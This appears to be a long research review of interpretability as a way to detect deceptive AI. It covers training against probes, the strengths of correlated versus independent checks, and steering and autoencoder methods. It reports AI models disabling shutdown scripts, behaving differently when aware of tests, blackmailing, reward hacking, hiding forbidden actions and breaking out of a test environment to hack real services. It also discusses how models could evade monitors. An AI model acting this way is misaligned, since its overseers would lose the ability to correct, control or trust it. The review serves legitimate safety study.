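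However, Plan B still scores 1, a gap that Byrnes acknowledged in his correction of February 13, 2026. The reward wouldn't directly create such a plan, but the system might reach one gradually if plans that partly avoided the probe earned partial rewards. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the equivalent for language models.

It is also unclear how to build a training method that uses internal signals. One commenter suggested gradient routing, which restricts which parameters a training signal can change, so that rewards based on a probe would update only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter acknowledged that such parameters may not exist, and that training might still undermine the probe indirectly.

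### The dispute over Goodfire

The argument became partly about money in February 2026, when Goodfire announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In a discussion that themanxloiner started on the forum LessWrong, a critic described Goodfire as a lab whose "whole value proposition" was to measure misalignment and train against the measurement. The critic suspected that only frontier AI companies, as customers or as buyers of Goodfire itself, could provide profits as large as investors expected. The critic also trusted Goodfire's judgement of the risks less because it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret.

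McGrath replied that he would endorse these techniques in a frontier training run only if there were a strong way to keep some tests independent of training. He also said that frontier companies would be terrible customers, because they are few and could easily develop the methods themselves. But he declined to rule out selling to them, saying that Goodfire might want to offer them monitoring tools and that a good alignment technique would be worthless if nobody used it "when it counts". He added that the company's default paperwork no longer included non-disparagement clauses. The critic was partly reassured but still didn't see how the company would make a profit.

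Nanda agreed that frontier companies would probably do the work themselves, but he thought the engineering would be difficult enough to delay them. Others replied that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days, and Nanda acknowledged that this version would be easier. Supporters also find this version the most promising, so engineering difficulty is a weak safeguard.

Balsam said that Goodfire would damage its own business if it made models impossible to monitor, because it sells monitoring tools and its customers include life sciences companies, financial firms and governments. This incentive is real, but it only protects monitoring of the behaviours that customers pay to monitor, which may not include deception. Goodfire also clearly has a commercial interest in training. Latent Space, introducing an interview with two Goodfire staff, called post-training, the stage after pretraining,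 the "first big wedge" for fixing faults such as reward hacking.

McGrath, too, would reserve some detectors for testing. He proposes using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and saving slower, more expressive ones for a thorough check before release, partly because tools that share assumptions about how models represent concepts could fail together. He told The Cognitive Revolution that developers shouldn't yet use these techniques on a frontier model. He would first want serious auditing games to show that audits work at least as well after such training as before. In these games, investigators look for a fault planted in a model.

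## The view that inspection is one partial source of evidence

Reserving a detector for tests and training a model against it both assume that the detector is usually right. Many interpretability researchers no longer expect to have such a detector for the hardest case, a capable model that conceals its aims. They still want to inspect models, but they expect less from each inspection and look for problems where partial knowledge would help.

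### The change of aim at Google DeepMind

For years, the field's main ambition was to reverse-engineer neural networks, like recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team said it had stopped pursuing this. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call its new approach pragmatic interpretability. The researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, find a task on today's models that can stand in for it (a proxy task), and judge their progress by their results on that task.

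Their experience with sparse autoencoders did much to change their minds. The team spent most of 2024 on them, and at first measured progress by how accurately a short list of features could rebuild an activation. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said he had learned little in the first half of that year. The accuracy scores improved, but nobody knew how much a given improvement mattered.

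The team learned more by testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe. Its progress report *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025) found the opposite. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on prompts unlike its training examples. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of that gap. A linear probe fitted to the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations also did worse than one fitted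 to the originals, which suggests that the autoencoders were discarding information about harm.

This result comes from one task, and there is some evidence on the other side. Nanda, Engels and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues in which autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information, though they did worse than the alternative on English-only data. Autoencoders have also been useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. Researchers used them to find, for example, that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. Nanda and Engels's team therefore gave the technique a lower priority but didn't call it useless. If researchers can already name the concept, they usually do better to collect examples of it and fit a probe.

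Sometimes the team doesn't need to examine a model's internals. In the study of apparent self-preservation mentioned earlier, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its chain of thought suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it, so the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority. Gemini then complied every time. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every such case.

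### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's team announced a similar shift a year later. It had mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey writes that it now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Examples include monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

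DeepMind's reasons had a lot to do with disappointing tools, whereas Anthropic's have more to do with how newer models behave. Written reasoning has become a weaker safeguard in models other than Claude too. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which its transcript may not show. Lindsey adds that alignment training often generalises poorly, so developers need better ways to predict its effects.

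The two teams also work differently. DeepMind's researchers like to set a proxy task early. When they explore without one, they aim to check after about two weeks whether the work has led to anything testable. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, Lindsey prefers to pick a puzzling behaviour and try whatever seems interesting until he understands it, using an objective task mostly as a final check. They consider his team of five unusually good at this and doubt that most researchers could safely copy the approach.

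### Why Nanda doesn't expect a guarantee

Neel Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) that neither inspection nor the study of outputs was on course to show with high reliability that a very capable model isn't deceptive. He still wanted to invest in inspection as one of several layers of defence. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours later that year, summarised him as thinking that the most ambitious version of interpretability research is "probably dead".

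To rule out deception, researchers would have to understand nearly everything in the model that could produce it, and they are far from doing so. When they make a sparse autoencoder larger, it finds real concepts that the smaller one had left in its error, the part they couldn't read. Nanda, Engels and colleagues suspect that models have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect it. Interpretability has made little progress on that tail.

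It takes much less to find evidence that a particular model is deceptive. Suppose that 10% of models are deceptive, and that an inspection finds signs of deception in 40% of these and in 1% of the honest ones. If it finds something, the chance that the model is deceptive rises from 10% to

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.040 / 0.049 ≈ 82%.

If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.060 / 0.951, or about 6%. A developer could reasonably hold back a release because of a positive finding, but finding nothing is hardly a reason to go ahead.

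### When several imperfect checks help

A developer who can't get one reliable check might combine several poor ones. If each of three checks misses 20% of deceptive models, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of those models (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

That figure depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that one deceptive model in ten recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. Each check can still have a miss rate of 20% overall if it misses one in nine of the remaining models, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But now the share that gets past all three is

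0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%.

Adding more checks of the same kind would never bring the combined miss rate below 10%. A developer who measured each check separately would find a 20% miss rate in both cases and couldn't tell whether the checks together missed 0.8% of deceptive models or more than twelve times as many.

For the same reason, a weaker check is sometimes the better one to add. Suppose a developer has a behavioural test that misses 20% of deceptive models. An AI reviewer reading the same transcripts misses only 10%, but the test also missed all of these models, so 10% still get through both. A probe that misses 40% is a worse detector by itself, but if its misses are independent of the test's, only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% get through both. This is the main argument for keeping inspection among a developer's checks even when it performs worse than other methods in a direct comparison.

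The example that Nanda uses most is the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in tests only once researchers had suppressed its awareness of being tested. More behavioural tests would probably have missed the misbehaviour, as the existing ones did. The researchers subtracted the difference between the model's activations on prompts that described a test and prompts that described a real user, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Nanda, Engels and colleagues note that the subtracted direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case the steering could have caused some of the bad behaviour it appeared to uncover, but they think this unlikely here.

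Inspection sometimes misses the same cases as other checks. If researchers fit a probe to examples of deception that an AI reviewer labelled, the probe may inherit the reviewer's blind spots. A model that is trying to avoid detection also has a reason to look innocent to every check it can anticipate. But if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, reviewers of their actions and of their chains of thought will increasingly miss the same cases. Inspection would then be more useful to the developer even if it became no more accurate.

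Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If each of the three checks wrongly flags 10% of honest models, independently of the others, about 27% of honest models will fail at least one check. A developer could investigate that many, but discarding them all would be very expensive.

### Whether practical goals crowd out understanding

Some critics think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh argues that research can be judged by what it teaches us about a model or by whether it improves a chosen measure of performance. Pragmatic researchers want to do well on both, but yogesh expects the second to become dominant because it is much easier to see. Methods that use a model's internals take more resources than methods that don't, and they must still outperform those methods to stay in use. Work that explains something about a model without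 outperforming the alternatives would then be dropped.

The essay's main example is the natural language autoencoder. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and the model writing the description may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. yogesh concludes that the tool fails as an explanation and may also fail as a safety monitor. This seems too harsh, since such descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to the badly translated training examples behind Claude's replies in Russian. They could check that lead in the training data without knowing exactly how the tool had produced it. The criticism is stronger for live monitoring, where there is often nothing comparable to check a description against.

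A commenter on the DeepMind post, called Richard in the replies, objected more broadly that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be used. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The DeepMind researchers accept that Richard might be right and that some of the field should do undirected work, but they think too many people already prefer it. They also point out that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher who thinks they know why a model does something can predict the effect of a particular change to the model, then make the change to test the prediction. This answers part of yogesh's worry, as long as laboratories reward a correct prediction even when it doesn't improve a product or a safety score.

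### Whether a model can be explained part by part

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raise the more basic objection that large models are complex systems, whose behaviour emerges from many interactions and can't be reduced to a tidy account of the parts. It may be impossible to compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts, much as a meteorologist can forecast a storm from pressure and temperature without following each molecule of air. Hendrycks had long been sceptical, and he commented under the DeepMind post that its outcome was "entirely foreseeable".

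This objection applies more to complete reverse-engineering than to inspection. Probes and steering already work with patterns across many neurons, and neither requires a full account of the model. The model's complexity does not prevent researchers from explaining one behaviour well enough to fix it, though it does make it harder to know what the explanation has left out.

Other researchers think the field gave up on individual neurons too early. Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped establish the idea that neurons are hopelessly mixed, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) he argues that he and others misread the evidence. Their best-known example was a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car concept across unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He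 also retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, adding newer architectural features that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of one kind of car, but didn't combine unrelated ones.

Cammarata reports similar results for language models. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks much of what looks like a mixture is a neuron extending its original job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect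 "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis, and he warns that the percentages depend on the activation threshold and on what counts as one job. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

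If he is right, researchers could study a model's own neurons without first training an autoencoder to untangle them, and would keep the information that autoencoders lose. That would weaken one of the main reasons for abandoning reverse-engineering. Studying neurons directly wouldn't necessarily produce better detectors, since Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons usually did worse than trained classifiers at recognising harmful text. Labelling every neuron also wouldn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce a decision.

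testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes a companion post from Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. But the reply points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on their unpublished architectures, and that one original purpose of the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. An average over ordinary text says little about those. If a model behaved deceptively in one conversation in a million, the activations responsible could be among the 92% and their removal would barely affect the average.

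## The view that inspection cannot by itself produce a safe successor

Some sceptics think that even if researchers could reliably tell when a model was planning to deceive them, the developer would still lack the most important knowledge, which is how to train a more capable model that doesn't plan to deceive them.

### What an alarm doesn't tell a developer

The best-known version of this argument is one item in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He argues that developers who discovered that a moderately capable system was planning to kill everyone still wouldn't know how to build a highly capable one that wasn't. He imagines that DeepMind refuses to run such a system and Facebook's AI researchers destroy the world with their own two years later, so the discovery only lets humanity die "with more dignity".

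In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an alarm that goes off whenever an AI notices that its preferences differ from those of its operators. The alarm wouldn't give anyone a way to make an AI that "deeply cares about good things". They accept that reading an AI's thoughts would help, but think it falls far short of understanding a mind in detail or knowing how to change it.

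Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, made a broader case in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He points out that atomic bombs are dangerous even though people fully understand how they work, and that being able to read a psychopath's mind wouldn't make anyone safe around him. Segerie would rather not create dangerous models at all, and he worries that interpretability research encourages people to build them first and try to align them afterwards.

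Segerie also says that nobody has claimed interpretability would be enough. The disagreement is over how much it can help with the work that follows an alarm.

### From detection to a lasting repair

To get from an alarm to a safer successor, a developer has to detect the fault, find its cause, find a change to training that removes it, and have good reason to believe the change will still work in a more capable model. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next.

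Developers can see a fault clearly and have no idea what causes it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad but don't realise that mercury is poisoning them. They give hallucination as a current example. Anyone can catch a model making things up, but they say that no engineer is close to knowing exactly which mechanisms are responsible.

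Knowing why an AI misbehaves may not tell a developer how to fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to subvert its operators because it is good at noticing and exploiting advantages of every kind, including that one. If they are right, a developer couldn't remove the cause without losing much of what makes the AI useful.

Developers can sometimes repair a fault without fully understanding it. Prasad and colleagues, for instance, reduced hallucinations without first tracing the mechanisms that produced them, but they could check claims in the model's output against web searches. Developers have no comparable way to check whether a model still has a particular goal.

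A rough calculation shows why better detection alone might achieve little. If a developer detects 90% of serious faults, finds the cause of half of those, finds a working repair for half of the ones it understands, and half of these repairs hold in the next model, the share of faults it permanently fixes is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 11%.

Perfect detection would raise this figure only to 12.5%, whereas finding the cause of every detected fault would double it to 22.5%. Inspection would therefore be much more useful if it also showed what caused the faults.

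### Why a repair might fail in a more capable model

According to *AGI Ruin*, a more capable model could surprise its developer with a problem that was absent at lower capability, or with the return of one that a first patch had suppressed. Yudkowsky's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for a long time human drives served that end well enough. Then people quickly developed many technologies, including contraception, which let them satisfy the same drives without having children. Soares calls the equivalent moment in AI the "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly generalise much further but its alignment doesn't.

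This is a single precedent, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, and the comparison is loose. Unlike evolution, which couldn't examine human brains or predict contraception, AI developers can at least try to inspect their systems, predict failures and adjust their methods in advance, although they may have little time to do so if capabilities rise quickly.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes a more specific mechanism in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks of a model as able to play many characters, and reinforcement learning selects the ones that score well. A weak model can play a villainous AI from fiction but is bad at imitating a real superintelligence, so training selects the fictional character. As the model improves, its imitation of a superintelligence scores better, and training begins to select that instead. Hubinger suspects that crude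 misbehaviour such as blackmail comes from the fictional character. Removing that misbehaviour from one model might do nothing about the subtler character that training would select in the next model.

Hubinger is more worried about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such tasks reward a model for acquiring resources and influence, and could give it lasting goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well in training to keep those goals. In early 2024, he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20–25%. In November 2025, he still considered it the most concerning possibility, and thought developers had done too little such training to learn much about it.

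If he is right, inspecting today's model may miss the fault because it isn't there yet. Even a model that would seize power given the chance needn't be thinking about it beforehand. In a passage Segerie quotes, Hubinger compares this to a factory cleaning robot, which has no need to plan for ending up in a jungle.

Developers can't safely wait to see what a very capable model does when it has a real opportunity to escape their control, so they have to infer what it will do from its behaviour in situations where it couldn't do much harm. Carlsmith (2025) calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*.

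### When few candidates are sound

The earlier comparison between discarding flagged models and training them until they pass assumed that half of all training runs produce sound models. The sceptics think the true share could be far lower for very capable models. Suppose it is 5%, and the detector again flags 80% of misaligned models and 10% of sound ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 50 are sound and 45 of these pass, but so do 190 of the 950 misaligned ones. The share of passing models that are sound is

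0.045 / (0.045 + 0.190) = 0.045 / 0.235 ≈ 19%.

The test almost quadruples the share of sound models, but a model that passes is still about four times as likely to be misaligned as sound. The developer would also need 22 training runs on average to get one sound model that passed, and couldn't tell it apart from the misaligned models that also passed. If more capable models were better at hiding their aims and the test caught only 40% of the misaligned ones, the share of sound models among those that passed would fall to about 7%.

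For 90% of the passing models to be sound, the detector would have to catch about 99.5% of the misaligned ones. A detector can only select among the models that training produces, so if none of them were sound, even a perfect detector couldn't find one. The developer would at least learn that every candidate had failed, which is valuable if the developer is willing to stop.

### Using a known cause to change the recipe

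Inspection could also help developers improve training, not just choose among trained models. In the same example, if inspection revealed why so many models were misaligned, and a change to training then raised the share of sound models from 5% to 50%, 82% of the models that passed the same detector would be sound.

A small example of this is the discovery of the training data behind Claude's replies in Russian. Hubinger mentions a more serious case, in which reward hacking during training made models much more broadly misaligned. Researchers have since found that inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts permit the hack, helps prevent this broader misalignment.

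Hubinger calls the misalignment that developers have met so far "the easy version". The models wrote their bad intentions in their chains of thought, and researchers could construct fake scenarios that brought out the misbehaviour, so they could test whether a repair had worked. Successful repairs in these cases are good evidence that a known cause can guide a repair when developers can reliably check the result, but weak evidence about faults that a model hides well.

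### Whether inspection could build a science of training

Inspecting many models might eventually teach researchers what kinds of models different training methods produce. A developer could then use a tested theory to choose the successor's training method, instead of guessing from the last model's faults. Richard Ngo, in a reply to Segerie, called interpretability the "clear best bet" for a more principled understanding of deep learning. He thought it was a mistake to demand a detailed account of the benefits in advance, since Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical uses.

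Segerie objects that interpretability has mostly explained things people had already discovered by other means. One of his examples is the induction head, a mechanism that helps a language model continue a repeated pattern. Researchers measuring models' performance noticed that the models suddenly acquired this ability during training, and looking inside showed only that the mechanism appeared at the same time. He also points out that the image generator DALL-E 2 couldn't spell but Google's Imagen could two months later, without anyone having studied the problem by looking inside the models.

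Another commenter gave a better example for Ngo's side. Researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had learned an internal representation of the game. Most theories of deep learning wouldn't have predicted this. The finding is a discovery about what training produces, but it concerns the information a model has learned rather than its goals, and safety depends on both.

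Segerie later wrote that he had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and techniques such as steering. The first reason now looks weaker, given Google DeepMind's disappointing results with autoencoders. But the alternative he preferred in 2023, keeping models reasoning in plain English and monitoring what they wrote, also looks weaker now.

In Carlsmith's proposal, a developer would first make sure that a model follows instructions where it can't do serious harm, and that it isn't faking its compliance. The developer would then study how the model's behaviour carries over from one harmless situation to another, until it could predict behaviour in dangerous ones. Inspection could help rule out faking, which would make all the later evidence unreliable. Carlsmith isn't sure that his outline counts as a plan, since most of it depends on scientific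 progress that nobody has made yet.

Hubinger wants to practise on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known fault. If the fault could be found only by inspection, researchers could try different repairs and learn which ones removed it. According to *AGI Ruin*, this kind of work requires researchers to foresee the dangerous problems, reproduce them early in a realistic form, and find solutions that still work on the real problems. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could do all of this. He expects training against a toy version to produce patches that would break in a superintelligence.

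Hubinger also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether inspection will get harder. He argues that a more capable model will be better at acting aligned in a test, but not obviously better at avoiding the thought that it is acting. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to find the thoughts of more capable AIs less and less comprehensible. Both could be right, because a model might still represent "this is a test" in a recognisable way while its plans became too complicated to follow. Inspection would then still help people judge when to discount good behaviour in a test, but it would help much less in working out how to repair the model.

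### Whether evidence of scheming would lead to a halt

A developer that finds a dangerous fault and can't repair it could still hold back the model or stop training its successor. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome this, since they think humanity should back off from building such systems altogether, but they doubt that companies would do it. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, they say that companies have seen AIs plan to steal their own weights and have found reasons to dismiss each incident, for example by saying that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test was contrived.

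Sometimes a company is right to dismiss an incident, as in the case of Gemini and the shutdown script. But if a company dismissed an escape attempt because the scenario was obviously fake, researchers could inspect the model for signs that it had recognised the scenario as fake. If they found none, the excuse would be much less convincing.

Events in 2026 partly contradict the prediction that nobody would stop. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with four other services. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company then paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns for the first time. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold on August 18. OpenAI had also judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity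 risk, a level at which its own policy required it to pause development.

However, the pause was partial and came late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The delay to Astra was also temporary, and by mid-November the independent tester Artificial Analysis was ranking a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

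OpenAI acted in response to an attack on other companies and a capability threshold it had set in advance. Neither depended on reading a model's intentions from its activations, so it is hard to know whether a company would stop for an internal finding alone, when no one had been harmed and the finding's meaning was open to dispute. It would probably be more likely to stop if it had decided beforehand which findings would require a pause. OpenAI now has a rule of this kind for its automated monitoring. Staff must immediately pause the training run or evaluation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

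OpenAI used the time mainly to improve containment by isolating test environments more strictly and adding monitoring, which increased the computing power needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. These measures could make the next model less able to do harm, but they don't show that it would be less inclined to do harm. In that respect the episode fits the sceptics' argument quite well, even though the company did stop.

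Yudkowsky also worried that a rival would carry on. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have developers pause together when one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It would be harder to coordinate a pause over evidence that a model has bad intentions. A company can demonstrate that its model can hack a server, but its rivals might not trust its interpretation of a probe, or might believe that their own models don't share the fault. They had less reason to believe this after the Hugging Face attack, because Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries.

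Segerie argues that coordination is far more valuable than interpretability because enough coordination would prevent disaster and no amount of interpretability would. But the two are partly connected, since governments and companies are more likely to coordinate if they believe the danger is real. Hubinger gives this as one of his reasons for building model organisms, which could provide evidence of the hard problems before they appear in a model already in use.

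## What inspection shows about a model's beliefs and plans

The sceptics imagine an alarm that would warn developers when a model was planning to deceive them. Building one would require a reliable way to tell what a model believes and plans in a single episode. The best evidence so far concerns a harmless kind of plan, the choice of a rhyme.

### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku considers possible rhymes before it writes the second line of a couplet. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the last word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how it did this, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, many of which people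 can interpret. In the copy, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

Because the copy was only approximate, the researchers treated this as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in the real model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose different words earlier in the line, ones that led towards "habit". Changing the planned word worked only at the line-break token. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

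Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may have improvised the rest, or their tool may have lacked features for the words it had planned. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

The test in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time was a repetition of this experiment. Besides changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the natural language autoencoder's description, they changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". If Δ is the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two versions, they replaced the model's activation h at the line break with

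h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where ‖ ‖ denotes the length of a vector and α sets the strength of the change. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", but some of the new lines came out garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description changed nothing in Opus 4.6, although it worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where the earlier team had located the planning. Opus 4.6 may hold its plan at another layer or spread it over several tokens.

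### Why changing an activation is stronger evidence than reading it

As with probes, researchers may be able to read a pattern that the model doesn't use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a pattern to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. If researchers change the pattern and the model's answer changes to match, the model is using the pattern.

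Anthropic's researchers tested this with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in the activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to write that word now or later. Researchers can see which words score highest, or swap one word's direction for another's. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that such swaps succeeded on 70% of similar two-step questions.

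Another of their experiments shows how reading the lens alone can mislead. They gave the model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether they asked the model to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. When they swapped the "Spanish" representation for "French", the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Someone who had only read the lens would have wrongly assumed that the model used the representation in all three tasks.

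Interventions can mislead too. Adding a direction for "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse" without altering any plan. That explanation is less plausible for an experiment in which researchers changed a rhyme in Sonnet 4.5. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model was going to end the next line with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

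Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went further by editing a word that had nothing to do with the output. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's descriptions and steered the model with the difference, which made it much more likely to give an odd number. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and didn't seem to occur in the publicly available version of the model.

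### How a natural language autoencoder describes an activation

Both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model under study. The describing half receives a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, with the activation h in place of one of the tokens, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The rebuilding half, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and produces an estimate of h, written AR(z). Training tries to reduce the loss

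L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where E denotes an average over many activations and descriptions. The rebuilding half learns to bring its estimates closer to the originals, while reinforcement learning rewards the describing half for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

Anthropic uses this indirect measure because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained,

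1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations differ from the average by a mean squared distance of 0.50, and the rebuilt ones miss by 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Guessing the average every time would give 0, and perfect rebuilding would give 1. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require a description to be true or even readable, so the two halves could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. They acknowledge that this builds in unknown biases. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and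 translated them into French. The rebuilt activations became only slightly less accurate, so the descriptions apparently conveyed most of their information through their ordinary meaning.

The share of variance explained is also a poor guide to whether a description has captured what matters. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* split the activation pattern for a concept into a part the lens could express in words and a remainder. The part in words made up only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. An autoencoder that explained 80% of the variance could therefore miss the small part that most affects what the model does.

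### Deciding which descriptions to believe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the autoencoder's claims about the text the model was reading to find out when they were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text's subject. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

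Because of these patterns, the researchers look for recurring themes when they read descriptions. They also tried deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim usually made the rebuilt activation worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

All of this evidence comes from claims about the text, which the researchers could check. Nobody knows how well the same rules work for claims about what the model is thinking. Repetition might be less reliable for those claims, because a describing model that tends to attribute suspicion to any model in a dramatic scenario could do so at successive tokens.

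### Measuring evaluation awareness that a model doesn't state

Anthropic's figures for unstated evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 depend on these descriptions. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each. An AI grader judged whether each description showed awareness of being tested. If at least one did, the transcript counted as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the AI grader.

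The researchers ran the method on 50 internal transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to see how often it would flag ordinary use. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations, and they took this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. Measured awareness of being tested was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. Stated awareness was above 5% only in the blackmail scenario.

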